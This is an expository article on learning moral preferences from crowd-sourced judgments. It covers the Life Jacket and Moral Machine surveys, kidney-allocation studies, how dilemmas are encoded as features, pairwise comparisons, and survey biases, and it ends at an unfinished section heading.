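# Learning moral preferences and rankings from crowd-sourced human judgments

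## What it means to train a model on moral judgments

To train a model on moral judgments, researchers put hard moral cases to many people, record their answers, and fit a computer program that predicts how those people would answer other cases. The practice draws on moral psychology, machine learning and the theory of voting, and began to grow faster around 2016. Mohsin, Kang and colleagues describe a simple example, the Life Jacket survey, in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*. A plane is about to crash, one life jacket remains, and more than one person on board needs it. Respondents, as outside observers, rank the passengers by who they would prefer to give it to.

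### From one answer to a prediction

Each page of the survey shows a scenario, which consists of a situation and a short list of people to choose among, called the alternatives. The page gives seven features of each person: age, gender, health, income level, number of dependents, the chance of surviving without the jacket, and how much the jacket would add to that chance. For one scenario, which every respondent saw, the researchers modelled four passengers on people who sailed on the Titanic.

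| Passenger | Age | Gender | Income | Health | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | male | low | great | 0 |
| B | 32 | male | low | great | 0 |
| C | 52 | female | high | great | 1 |
| D | 5 | female | high | great | 0 |

All four have the same odds: no chance without the jacket, 32% with it.

Suppose a respondent ranks the four passengers D, C, A, B. (The passengers come from the survey, but this ranking is invented.) The ranking contains six pairwise comparisons: D over C, D over A, D over B, C over A, C over B and A over B. Each comparison becomes a training example. The input is the features of the two passengers, and the label, which the model has to reproduce, is the respondent's choice between them. Every respondent ranked the passengers in seventeen scenarios, most with only two passengers, for a total of thirty comparisons per respondent.

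The model is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a few categories. Mohsin and colleagues drop ties, so for two passengers there are only two categories, "prefers the first" and "prefers the second", and the classifier is a function *f*(*a*, *b*) whose value is 1 or 0. Training adjusts *f* until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, and the examples used to do this are the training data.

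The six comparisons above fit more than one rule. The rule "female passengers first, and within a gender the younger first" reproduces all six, but so does "high income first, and at equal income the younger first", because both female passengers are rich and both men are poor. If the choice were between a rich man of forty and a poor woman of forty, the first rule would give the jacket to her and the second would give it to him. The ranking doesn't show which rule describes this respondent. The other sixteen scenarios help, since the researchers drew those passengers from a pool of 5,000 that they had generated largely at random, so income and gender vary separately. But thirty comparisons spread over seven features will still be consistent with many rules.

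For this reason researchers keep back some of the answers, called the held-out data, fit the model to the rest, and count how many of the held-out answers it gets right. A model can score much higher on the data it was trained on than on the held-out data. The biggest neural network that Mohsin and colleagues tried, a flexible model with many adjustable numbers, matched 90% of the comparisons in its training data and 64% of the held-out ones, where a coin toss would get 50%. A method that learns simple priority rules like the two above scored 78% and 62%, so most of the network's apparent advantage probably came from memorizing its training data.

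The 64% was measured on held-out answers, which the respondent had given. When the model ranks passengers this person never saw, there is no true answer to compare with its ranking, so the 64% is a fair guide only to the extent that the new passengers resemble those the respondent judged.

### Dilemmas with one means of rescue

*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* defines a moral dilemma as a situation that involves two inconsistent norms. The jacket question easily fits this definition, because saving the young, saving the person whom others depend on and saving the person whom the jacket would help most are all reasonable norms, and they can favour three different passengers. It is also a lifeboat-style dilemma, in which several people have a claim to one scarce means of rescue. Kidney allocation is the closest real case, and it is one reason why this research has practical importance.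 Hospitals have fewer kidneys than patients who need them, and algorithms already help to match kidneys to patients.

The trolley problem raises a distinction between doing and allowing harm that lifeboat cases mostly avoid. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes a runaway train that will kill one person unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill one other person. The outcomes are symmetrical, yet many people think it wrong to divert the train, because doing harm seems worse to them than allowing it. In a lifeboat case, handing over a life jacket is the same act whoever receives it, so the choice depends almost entirely on facts about the passengers. This makes the dilemma easy to write down as data, but it also leaves out much of what people care about in morality.

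### Rules by hand and rules from answers

A programmer could build a machine that settles the jacket question without a survey, by encoding the rule "women and children first." This is the top-down approach, in which a designer chooses the moral rules and encodes them. For example, according to *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, the German Ethics Commission's rule 9 is that driverless cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save occupants. The bottom-up approach starts from people's answers and fits a model to find a pattern in them.

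Writing moral rules for a machine by hand is harder than it looks, as Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) explain in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*. The rule "don't kill" doesn't specify any movement of a machine's parts, so the machine would first have to recognise which movements amount to killing in which circumstances, and that seems to take something like general intelligence. Where a code of rules does apply, it will sometimes produce a result that people find unacceptable, and sometimes no result at all because its writers did not foresee the case. For example, "women and children first" would give a life jacket to a dying woman whose chance of survival it would barely change, ahead of a healthy man whose chance it would raise by fifty percentage points, and it gives no way to choose between two seven-year-old boys. Greene and colleagues cite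 Aristotle, who wanted judges to have the virtue of equity, the ability to correct the law or fill its gaps by their own judgment.

A trained classifier returns an output for any two lists of features, including pairs on which the respondents have no settled view. Whether its outputs are acceptable depends on the respondents. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* reports the worry that bias, prejudice, ignorance and egoism make human behaviour morally sub-optimal as training data. Conitzer and colleagues reply to a related objection, that a machine which learns from people can at best equal them. They argue that individual mistakes may cancel out when many people's views are combined, and that a learning algorithm may settle on a classifier that disagrees with some of the labels it was trained on. Combining views works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but it does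 not remove a prejudice that most respondents share.

The two approaches are also less distinct than their names suggest, because somebody still has to choose the features. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it matters that a possible kidney recipient once made a large donation to medical research. Respondents' answers cannot settle that if the form has no field for donations. Mohsin and colleagues printed each passenger's income on the form, which let respondents who might never have asked about income use it as a reason. Mohsin and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches, with the designer fixing the order of some features in advance and the algorithm learning the rest.

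### The early proposals

Greene and colleagues considered group decisions in which people and machines each rank the options and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner. An ordinary voting rule doesn't stop a group from choosing something morally wrong. They asked whether ethical principles could enter the vote as the preferences of one more participant, a "dummy agent", or needed separate treatment. They leaned towards separate treatment, sketching firm constraints for basic prohibitions and more flexible, prioritised ones for common-sense morality.

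In *Moral Preferences*, a talk in a 2016 Machine Intelligence Research Institute colloquium series, Rossi pointed out that an ethical theory orders actions from better to worse, much as a person's tastes do. One could then merge the two orderings and give the moral one priority. For example, a butler robot should make dinner, but it should not cook the cat when the fridge is empty. It was less clear where the moral ordering would come from. Rossi thought that top-down rules work only in very narrow domains, that learning from behaviour could miss basic principles, and that getting a moral ordering from people would be even harder than finding out their ordinary preferences.

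Conitzer and colleagues proposed describing dilemmas by their morally relevant features, asking people for the right action in each, and training classifiers on the answers. For cases where people disagree, one of their suggestions was "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote". A computer uses each person's model to predict how that person would rank the options, then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Greene and Rossi treat morality as a separate limit on what people want. In a vote among models, by contrast, the moral content comes entirely from the respondents, and there is no independent check unless somebody adds one.

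In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) credited Greene and Conitzer with the idea and built a working version. They used the answers of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

### Explaining, predicting, deciding

The Moral Machine's creators wanted to know how people judge such crashes. Noothigattu and colleagues write that their own work began when they realised the same answers could also be used to automate decisions. *Computational ethics* (2022) likewise uses one framework both to characterise human moral judgment and to inform the engineering of ethical AI. A more modest aim, between explaining how people judge and deciding what a machine should do, is to predict what a given person or group would say. All three aims can use the same data and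 even the same code, so success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) show how training models on moral judgments can help explain those judgments. They trained several models on 80% of about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions and tested them on the rest. A neural network predicted 77.4% of the held-out decisions. A simpler model, which adds up a value for each character and then adjusts for swerving and for crossing illegally, predicted 76.3%. Agrawal and colleagues then looked for the dilemmas where the network did better. When a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally, 78% of people spared the woman. The network predicted 80%, while the simpler model predicted 41%. People were evidently treating "human against animal" as a separate type of case, in which the traffic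 signal hardly matters. Adding six such types to the simpler model raised its accuracy to 77.1%. This improved prediction by less than one point but helped much more with explanation, because a reader can inspect every term in the model.

Even a readable model may not describe how anyone thinks. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty people about who should receive a kidney. They distinguish a model that gives the same answer as a person from one that reaches it in the same way. Their participants ignored some features to keep the choice simple, or gave the patients points and compared totals. Half of them used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way, so that a difference in age, for example, might count only beyond a certain point. A weighted sum can match many of these choices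 without resembling the process behind them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) presents models that follow people's decision process more closely, and on kidney data they were at least as accurate as every standard method in the comparison. But accuracy can't show that a model has the process right, so researchers also need evidence from outside the choices, such as the reasons people give.

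Someone who only wants to predict moral judgments can ignore the process behind them, but still needs to know whose answers the labels are, and to what question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), a study of how language models handle the choice of whether to report a wrongdoer who may be a friend or relative, distinguishes what is morally right, what a human would do and what the model itself decides. The Life Jacket form asked a different question, whom the respondent would *prefer* to give the jacket to. A model trained on those labels predicts stated preferences, and may well be wrong about what the same people would call right or would do in the cabin. It also predicts the preferences of a particular crowd, in this case Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, about two-thirds of them men. Predicting a group's judgments requires knowing the proportions, as Agrawal and colleagues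 point out, because a dilemma that splits people 90 to 10 differs from one that splits them 60 to 40, even if the majority answer is the same. Individual opinions can change too, as they did for four of the twenty participants during the kidney interviews.

The wording of a dilemma, or the order in which several dilemmas appear, can change people's answers. Conitzer and colleagues note that a system meant to predict human judgments has to reproduce these effects, while one meant to make coherent judgments may have to avoid them. Past some point, then, a system that predicts human judgments more accurately could be worse at deciding what a machine should do.

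The numbers inside a model can mislead in a similar way. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point against a parallel study by Freedman and colleagues, which used weights of that kind to break ties in kidney exchange.

Above all, a machine's designers need a reason to let respondents' answers influence its decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that society's combined opinion can substitute for the true ethical principles because ethicists have not agreed on them. They would use the vote only after every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and only if the law does not settle the matter. A model's accuracy on held-out data neither supports nor undermines this argument. Mohsin and colleagues warn against deploying any model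 trained on the Life Jacket data as an "ethical AI model" because their respondents do not represent any population.

Researchers usually start by describing a dilemma as a set of alternatives and features. They then run the survey, fit a model to each respondent, and determine how many answers they need for a good fit. Next, they combine the individual models into one decision and test whether the answers are stable enough to serve as labels. Some researchers skip the list of features and train on dilemmas written in ordinary prose. These steps do not determine what anyone may use the result for.

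## Describing a dilemma as alternatives and features

Before a model can learn from people's answers to a dilemma, a researcher has to describe the dilemma in numbers. The model cannot use any fact that the numbers leave out, so the researcher's choice of what to include limits what it can learn.

### Alternatives, scenarios and answers

An alternative is a list of feature values, (*x*₁, ..., *x*ₖ). Each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take. In the Life Jacket survey, gender has two possible values and number of dependents has six. A scenario is a finite set of alternatives, plus the situation they share. The situation (the crashing plane, the single jacket) is the same on every page of the survey, so it usually doesn't appear in the data.

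Noothigattu and colleagues allow the set of possible alternatives to be infinite, since a feature like age can vary continuously and a driverless car could encounter almost any combination of features on the road. A model of passengers has to compute scores from features because nobody has judged most of the passengers it will be applied to, whereas a model of an election with ten candidates can store a score for each.

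An answer is a weak ordering of the alternatives. For any two of them, the respondent prefers one, prefers the other, or ranks them equally. The ordering is transitive, so a respondent who ranks D above C and C above A also ranks D above A. Three passengers have thirteen possible weak orderings: six without ties, six in which exactly two passengers tie, and one in which all three tie.

### From rankings to pairs

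A ranking of *m* alternatives contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Each alternative is compared with *m* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Two passengers therefore give one comparison, three give three and four give six. Each Life Jacket respondent ranked twelve pairs of passengers, four sets of three and one set of four, which gives thirty comparisons (12 + 12 + 6).

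Those thirty comparisons carry less information than thirty separate questions would. If a respondent ranks D above C and C above A, it follows that D ranks above A. Training a model on the first two comparisons and testing it on the third therefore partly reveals the answer, so it is safer to hold out whole scenarios.

One way to avoid the dependence is to use each alternative in only one comparison. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), a statistics paper on how to tell whether two groups have different preferences, gives a method that does this. It can split the ranking D, C, A, B into two comparisons, D over C and A over B, and discard the other four. The two are independent under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of how people produce rankings. In that model, a person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and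 so on, and alternatives with higher scores are more likely to be picked at every step.

For complete rankings this sacrifice is often unnecessary. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain that under the Plackett-Luce model a researcher can treat all the pairs as independent and still get the right scores, given enough answers. This can fail for incomplete rankings. Suppose a survey asks people only to sort four passengers into two who should come first and two who should come last. Each answer contains four comparisons, but fitting scores to them in the usual way gives estimates that stay wrong however many people answer. Comparisons avoid this error if the answer shows whether each other alternative ranks above or below the preferred one, and if the researcher compares the preferred one with everything below it at equal weight. A survey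 that asks only for the favourite meets these conditions and yields three of the six possible comparisons.

Pairs also give a simple measure of how similar two rankings are, called Kendall's tau. For rankings without ties, it is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C disagree about A and B but agree that both come before C, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings score +1 and opposite rankings −1. Mohsin and colleagues compared how important respondents said each of the seven features was with the order that best fitted their choices, and found an average tau of 0.37. If there are no ties, that means agreement on roughly two pairs in three.

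### Three descriptions

Each alternative in the Life Jacket survey describes one person. The same is true of the kidney survey in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), where respondents choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the Moral Machine, each alternative describes a whole group of people and animals on one side of a crash.

| | Life Jacket passenger | Moral Machine outcome | Kidney patient |
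|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 7 | 22, plus the total number of characters | 8 |
| Who is at stake | age (5–72), gender, income (low, mid, high), dependents (0–5) | counts of 20 character types, such as girl, elderly man, female doctor, dog | child dependents, past violent crimes, drinks per day before diagnosis, weekly working hours after the transplant |
| Health | great, small problems, moderate problems, terminally ill | only through types such as "large man" and "male athlete" | obesity, in five levels |
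| Chances and benefits | survival without the jacket (1–40%), increase with it (1–50 points) | none | life years gained, chance of rejecting the kidney |
| Circumstances | none | passengers or pedestrians; crossing legally, illegally or with no signal | years on the waiting list |

Turning a scenario into numbers means choosing a code for every word. For the Life Jacket, let female be 1 and male 0, let health run from 0 (great) to 3 (terminally ill), and let income run from 0 to 2. Two of the passengers in the Titanic scenario, in the order age, gender, health, income, dependents, survival without the jacket and increase with it, are then:

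- A = (21, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 32)
- D = (5, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 32)

Subtracting A from D gives (−16, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), so the two alternatives differ only in age, gender and income. A respondent who prefers D because of its features must be responding to at least one of these.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) shows a scene with two characters. If the car stays on course, it kills a female doctor who is crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills a male doctor who is crossing with it. Let pedestrian be 0 and passenger 1, and let legality be 1 for legal, 0 for no signal and −1 for illegal. The female doctor's side then has 0 for pedestrian, −1 for legality, 1 in the "female doctor" column, 0 in the nineteen other character columns, and a total of 1 character. The male doctor's side differs only in having 1 for legality and its character count in the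 "male doctor" column.

The example that Keswani and colleagues give of a kidney scenario is easier to write out in full. The order is dependents, life years gained, drinks, crimes, obesity, working hours, years waiting and percentage chance of rejection:

- A = (4, 25, 3, 0, 1, 50, 9, 1)
- B = (3, 15, 4, 0, 3, 0, 3, 10)

### What the numbers leave out

Mohsin and colleagues let respondents decide what "low" and "high" income mean, so two people who both favour the rich may have different incomes in mind. Coding health as a number from 0 to 3 adds the assumption that the step from great health to small problems is as large as the step from moderate problems to terminal illness. The obesity scale in the kidney survey runs from 0 for underweight to 4 for morbidly obese, and a model with a single weight for it has to treat underweight as either the best value or the worst, although many respondents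 would presumably favour normal weight. A researcher can instead give each category its own yes-or-no feature, but then the model has more weights to learn from the same answers.

The Moral Machine's characters are even cruder. The label "boy" could mean a six-year-old or a fifteen-year-old, and because each character has only one label, none can be both elderly and a doctor. Counting characters also leaves out any relationships between them. A woman and a girl crossing together produce the same counts whether or not they are mother and daughter.

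The main strength of the Life Jacket description is that it includes each person's chances of survival. In an invented example, P has a 20% chance of surviving without the jacket and gains 30 percentage points from it, while Q has a 40% chance and gains 10. Giving the jacket to P leaves them with chances of 50% and 40%, or 0.9 expected survivors. Giving it to Q leaves them with 20% and 50%, or 0.7. Someone who wants the most expected survivors therefore needs to compare only the gains, while someone who wants to help the worst-off looks at the chances without the jacket.

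The kidney description lists the life years a patient would gain but not how long the patient would live without a transplant, so a patient who would go from 7 years to 15 looks the same as one who would go from 2 to 10. It also lists the chance of rejection, and a respondent might well multiply the years gained by the chance that the kidney is not rejected. This gives about 25 × 0.99 = 24.75 expected extra years for patient A and about 15 × 0.90 = 13.5 for patient B. A model that only adds up weighted features can't represent this multiplication exactly.

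In the Moral Machine's main survey, everyone the car hits dies. The website's icons for injury and for an unknown result appear only where visitors design their own scenes. Noothigattu and colleagues list the lack of probabilities and degrees of harm among the limitations of their work. On a real road, it would rarely be certain that a collision will kill one group and that swerving will save it.

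The set of alternatives can also be incomplete. A Moral Machine visitor has to spare one group or the other and cannot answer that the car should ignore gender or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent preference for treating lives unequally came from the trolley-style format. A weak ordering can partly express the view that lives should be treated equally, because it lets a respondent rank two people equally. But Mohsin and colleagues dropped ties before training, which removes the answers that most clearly express an equal claim.

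### Choosing an act

Respondents choose a person in the Life Jacket and kidney surveys, but they choose an act in the small trolley survey that Hammond and Belle (2018) ran for *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*. A train is heading for whoever is on the main track, and another person or group is on a side track. The respondent can do nothing, flip a switch to divert the train, push those on the side track into the train's path, or jump in front of the train and save everyone else. The switch works with probability 0.6 and the push with probability 0.8.

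With five people on the main track and one on the side track, the acts compare as follows.

| Act | Who dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | the five | 5 |
| Flip the switch | the one if it works, otherwise the five | 2.6 |
| Push | the one if it works, otherwise the five | 1.8 |
| Jump | the respondent | 1 |

A description that listed only the people at risk would make flipping and pushing identical, though many people find pushing much worse.

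Hammond and Belle used six possible occupants of the tracks: one person, five people, a hundred people, a pet, a best friend and the respondent's family. Placing a different occupant on each track gives 6 × 5 = 30 contexts. They recorded each answer as 23 yes-or-no variables: six for each track, four for the acts, and seven for who survives, including the respondent. These variables have over eight million combinations, but logical rules remove nearly all of them as impossible, such as those with the family on both tracks. Six cases remain in each context, or 180 in all, because doing nothing and jumping have one possible result each, while flipping and pushing have two each.

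They used 360 data points, an average of twelve per context, to train a model of how likely each act is. In all thirty contexts, the act the model rated most likely was the one the majority chose. Because this compares the model with the survey it was trained on, it is evidence of good fit more than of good prediction. Their system can also assign blame under uncertainty. In one example, someone flips the switch to save a hundred people but cannot see whether the side track holds five strangers or their own family. Raising the probability that it is the family from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the blame score for the family's deaths from 0.264 to 0.554.

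The survey's description of acts has two weaknesses. First, the switch has a 60% chance of working and the push an 80% chance in everyScenario, so we can't tell from the answers how much more reliable the push would have to be than the switch for people to choose it. Second, Hammond and Belle estimated a weight for each of the seven lives but none for the acts themselves, so a reluctance to push can only appear as a distortion in the model's estimates of how much respondents value the people on the tracks.

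### Generating scenarios

Even if only whole numbers are counted, the ranges in the Life Jacket survey allow nearly 20 million different passengers. Mohsin and colleagues sampled passengers by drawing each feature at random, with every value equally likely, and then combined the passengers at random. They added rules to prevent implausible people. For example, nobody under 15 has dependents or a high income, and nobody over 65 has more than three dependents. The Titanic passengers came from a separate process, and these rules would have excluded passenger D, a five-year-old with a high income.

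Random pairs can be lopsided. In the kidney example above, patient A is better on all seven features that differ, by most people's standards. Almost any sensible rule would favour A, so choosing A is weak evidence of which rule a respondent follows. Keswani and colleagues drew the features in most of their pairs independently and at random, but they also designed six pairs with a set number of trade-offs. In one of the hardest, four features favour each patient. Patient A has waited longer (nine years against seven), would work more hours, has no violent crimes (B has two) and is of normal weight (B is underweight). Patient B has more dependents (four against two), would gain more life years, drinks less and has a lower chance of rejection.

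The Moral Machine generates most of its scenes to isolate one trade-off. A session has thirteen scenes, two for each of six contrasts and one completely random. The contrasts are humans against pets, higher against lower social status, women against men, young against old, fit against less fit, and more characters against fewer. For a gender scene, the program draws one to five female characters and puts their male counterparts on the other side, so a female athlete faces a male athlete. For a scene about numbers, it starts with identical groups and adds characters to one. It then chooses at random which group dies if the car swerves, whether a group is inside the car, and what the crossing signals show. This yields about 26 million distinct scenes, not counting the completely random ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* uses the same six contrasts and three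 extra factors to generate dilemmas for chatbots.

Isolating a trade-off makes the result easy to interpret, but the size of the effect depends on the mix of scenes. For most of the experiment, no scene set one group of men against another. Awad and colleagues expect that including such same-type scenes equally often would halve the measured effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species, and increase those of swerving, legality and being a passenger. Mohsin and colleagues chose passengers at random partly because they hoped to capture how features depend on one another. For example, a respondent might favour the young only when nobody else has dependents, and a scene that varies only age would not reveal this pattern.

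### When two principles fit the same answers

A visitor who spares the man in the scene with the two doctors may favour men, favour people who obey the signal, or prefer that the car doesn't swerve. Because signals and lanes are assigned at random, researchers can estimate each preference separately from many visitors' answers. Awad and colleagues found that visitors were six percentage points more likely to choose an outcome if the car stayed on course. But the 22 features that Noothigattu and colleagues list don't include whether the car swerves, so a model with those features can't learn this preference, however many answers it is trained on.

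Leaving features out on purpose has similar effects. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* scores Moral Machine visitors by how often their answers follow or break the principles of several ethical theories. It leaves out gender, fitness, social status and profession because the theories don't distinguish people by them. The two doctors are then described as two adults who differ in whether they are crossing legally, and a visitor who spared the man because he was a man would get credit for respecting the law.

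Correlated features can distort results even when the list includes all of them. In the Moral Machine, only pedestrians can cross illegally. If visitors cared only about punishing illegal crossing, they would spare pedestrians less often than passengers overall, and a simple count would make them appear to favour passengers. Awad and colleagues therefore use only scenes without signals to estimate the effect of being a passenger.

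The total number of characters in the Moral Machine data is an extreme case, because it is exactly the sum of the twenty character counts (dogs and cats included). A model that gives each character a weight of 1 and the total a weight of 0 scores every group the same as a model that gives each character 0 and the total 1. The first set of weights could be read as a belief in the worth of each individual and the second as a belief in saving the greater number, but both models always make the same predictions. The weight on the total therefore can't be read as a measure of how much respondents care about numbers.

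The Life Jacket data has a subtler overlap, because the passenger who is worse off without the jacket often gains more from it. Mohsin and colleagues set the chance of survival with the jacket to at least 41% for the passengers they generated, so that it would always exceed the chance without it. A passenger with a 5% chance without the jacket therefore gains at least 36 percentage points, while one with a 38% chance may gain as few as 3. When the worse-off passenger also gains more, "help the worst-off" and "save the most expected lives" pick the same person, so more answers about such pairs would not show which principle people follow. A choice between a passenger who would go from 5% to 41% and one who would go from 38% to 88% would show this, because the first is worse off but the second gains more.

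## Running the survey

Mohsin and colleagues paid several hundred people to judge scenarios by filling in a form, while the Moral Machine collected judgments through a website open to anyone.

### The Life Jacket survey

Between October and December 2020, Mohsin and colleagues recruited 700 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They advertised 17 scenarios and a completion time of five to seven minutes, and paid $0.85, or roughly $7 to $10 an hour. They later excluded 27 people because of noisy data, which left 673.

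Respondents could first give their age, gender and education. They then read a short description of the crash and ranked the passengers in each scenario. Each person made thirty comparisons, for a total of 20,190. Finally, respondents scored the importance of each feature from 0 to 10 and wrote a short explanation of their choices.

Each respondent judged 17 scenarios, 15 of which the researchers drew at random. This spread the answers over many combinations of features, but hardly any two people judged the same set of passengers, and a vote requires many rankings of the same alternatives. The researchers therefore divided the respondents into 28 groups of about 25 and gave each group its own three-passenger scenario. Everyone also ranked the four Titanic passengers. To test a model, the researchers held out the answers to these shared scenarios, trained the model on the rest, and checked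 whether a vote among the predicted rankings picked the same passenger as a vote among the real ones.

Groups of 25 are small enough that one person changing their mind can change the winner, for example if three passengers get 9, 8 and 8 first places. The Titanic vote is much steadier, and it let the researchers compare their models with the rule "women and children first", but it covers only one scenario, and the passengers differ in only four features.

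The importance scores are a check on the models, because respondents state directly what a model infers from their choices. On average, respondents rated age and health as highly important, and gender and income as less important than the other features. Yet for many of them, the lexicographic rule that best fitted their choices ranked income and gender above both survival chances. Mohsin and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the survival chances when choosing between specific passengers. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit that income mattered to them. The written explanations can reveal reasons that scores can't capture, for instance that age mattered only when one passenger was a child.

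The typical respondent was in their thirties, and 28% had completed college. Mohsin and colleagues did not restrict the survey to any country.

### The Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues opened their website in June 2016 and had translated it into nine more languages by March 2017. A visitor sees two drawings of a crash under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on the preferred outcome. After a session of 13 dilemmas, the site shows a summary, which can be shared with friends, of which characters the visitor spared most and how the visitor's priorities compare with other people's. By December 2017, 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues trained their voting system on 18,254,285 of these decisions from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each, or about one session.

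Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, they subtracted the probability that visitors spare older characters from the probability that they spare younger ones, averaging over everything else that varied. The difference was 49 percentage points, which corresponds to sparing the younger group about three times in four when the choice is between a younger and an older group.

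The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured, less strongly, people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, and women. The two weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

About 493,000 visitors answered an optional survey on their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. When Awad and colleagues split them into two groups by each trait, both groups always leaned the same way. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, but women did so more strongly.

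Answers differed more between countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Respondents from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. A model trained on one country's answers could therefore make poor predictions for another.

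### What self-selection does

The Moral Machine surveyed whoever visited its website rather than recruiting a balanced sample. Among the visitors who gave their demographic details, 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues compared the American visitors with census data and found that men and young people were overrepresented.

A standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to reweight the answers. If a sample has 25 women and 75 men but the population is half women and half men, each woman's answer gets a weight of 2 and each man's a weight of 2/3. Awad and colleagues reweighted their United States data this way, using age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers.

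Reweighting corrects only for traits that the researchers recorded, so it would miss any difference in how crashes are judged between a young man who seeks out a website about driverless cars and another with the same income and education who doesn't. Bigman and Gray put simplified versions of the same forced choices to roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain, and their results closely matched the Moral Machine's. Self-selection therefore probably did not create the main preferences, at least in those two countries. It could still have changed how strong they appeared, and the average for a country with only a hundred or so participants may be far off.

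### Few people or many

| | Life Jacket | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 673 paid workers | 2.3 million unpaid visitors |
| Comparisons | 20,190 | 39.61 million |
| Comparisons per person | 30 | about 17 on average |
| Form of answer | ranking of two to four people, ties allowed | choice between two outcomes |
| Scenarios shared on purpose | one by everyone, 28 by groups of about 25 | none |
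| Other answers | importance scores, written reasons, demographics | optional demographics and importance sliders |

The Moral Machine's size makes its averages precise. The standard error of the 49-point age effect is less than a tenth of a point, and there are enough visitors to compare 130 countries. The data are much less informative about any one visitor, since a session contains only two dilemmas designed to test age. The Life Jacket survey has thirty comparisons per person, about twice as many as Noothigattu and colleagues had, though even thirty may not be enough.

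The Moral Machine is also a poor test of predicted votes. It has about 26 million possible dilemmas and 40 million decisions, so the average dilemma has one or two answers, and there is usually no real vote to compare with the predicted one. Each dilemma also has only two outcomes, so plurality and Borda count (two common voting rules) always pick the same winner. They can disagree when there are three or more alternatives, which is a good reason to collect rankings.

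### Wording and order

In the Life Jacket form, respondents choose whom to save by choosing whom to give the jacket to. Bigman and Gray's options also stated who would die, so respondents chose whether the car should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. Some respondents had a third option, to treat the two groups' lives equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but when the third option was available, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

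The Moral Machine's creators replied to Bigman and Gray that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. The third option could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which would make it less attractive. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had worded the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, but on half of the questions support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of that drop may come from a difference in respondents, because the first study recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants to researchers, and the second through Mechanical Turk.

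The creators also had unpublished data. About 586,000 visitors had used sliders after a session to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The preferences for humans, more lives, the young and legal crossing remained, but the preference for high-status characters did not, since the most common position on that slider was equal treatment. The wording and the options offered can therefore create or remove some preferences, while others are more stable. None of these studies varied only whether people chose whom to save or whom to sacrifice, so the size of that effect remains unclear.

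Using pictures or text can also affect people's answers. Moral Machine visitors who clicked to read a written description of the characters showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the drawings, although every preference went in the same direction. This may be because the visitors who chose to read the description were more careful.

The order of questions and the side of the screen are easier to deal with, because a computer can randomise both. Awad and colleagues found that their estimates barely depended on whether a dilemma came early or late in the session, or on whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right. A person may still favour the left-hand picture, but randomising makes that habit unrelated to the features, so it averages out over millions of answers. In thirty comparisons from a single person it may not average out, and it could then appear as a moral preference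 in a model of that person. A similar problem can arise when everyone sees the same scenario. If the form always listed the Titanic passengers in the same order, the same passenger would get any advantage of being listed first in all 673 responses.

### Attention and pay

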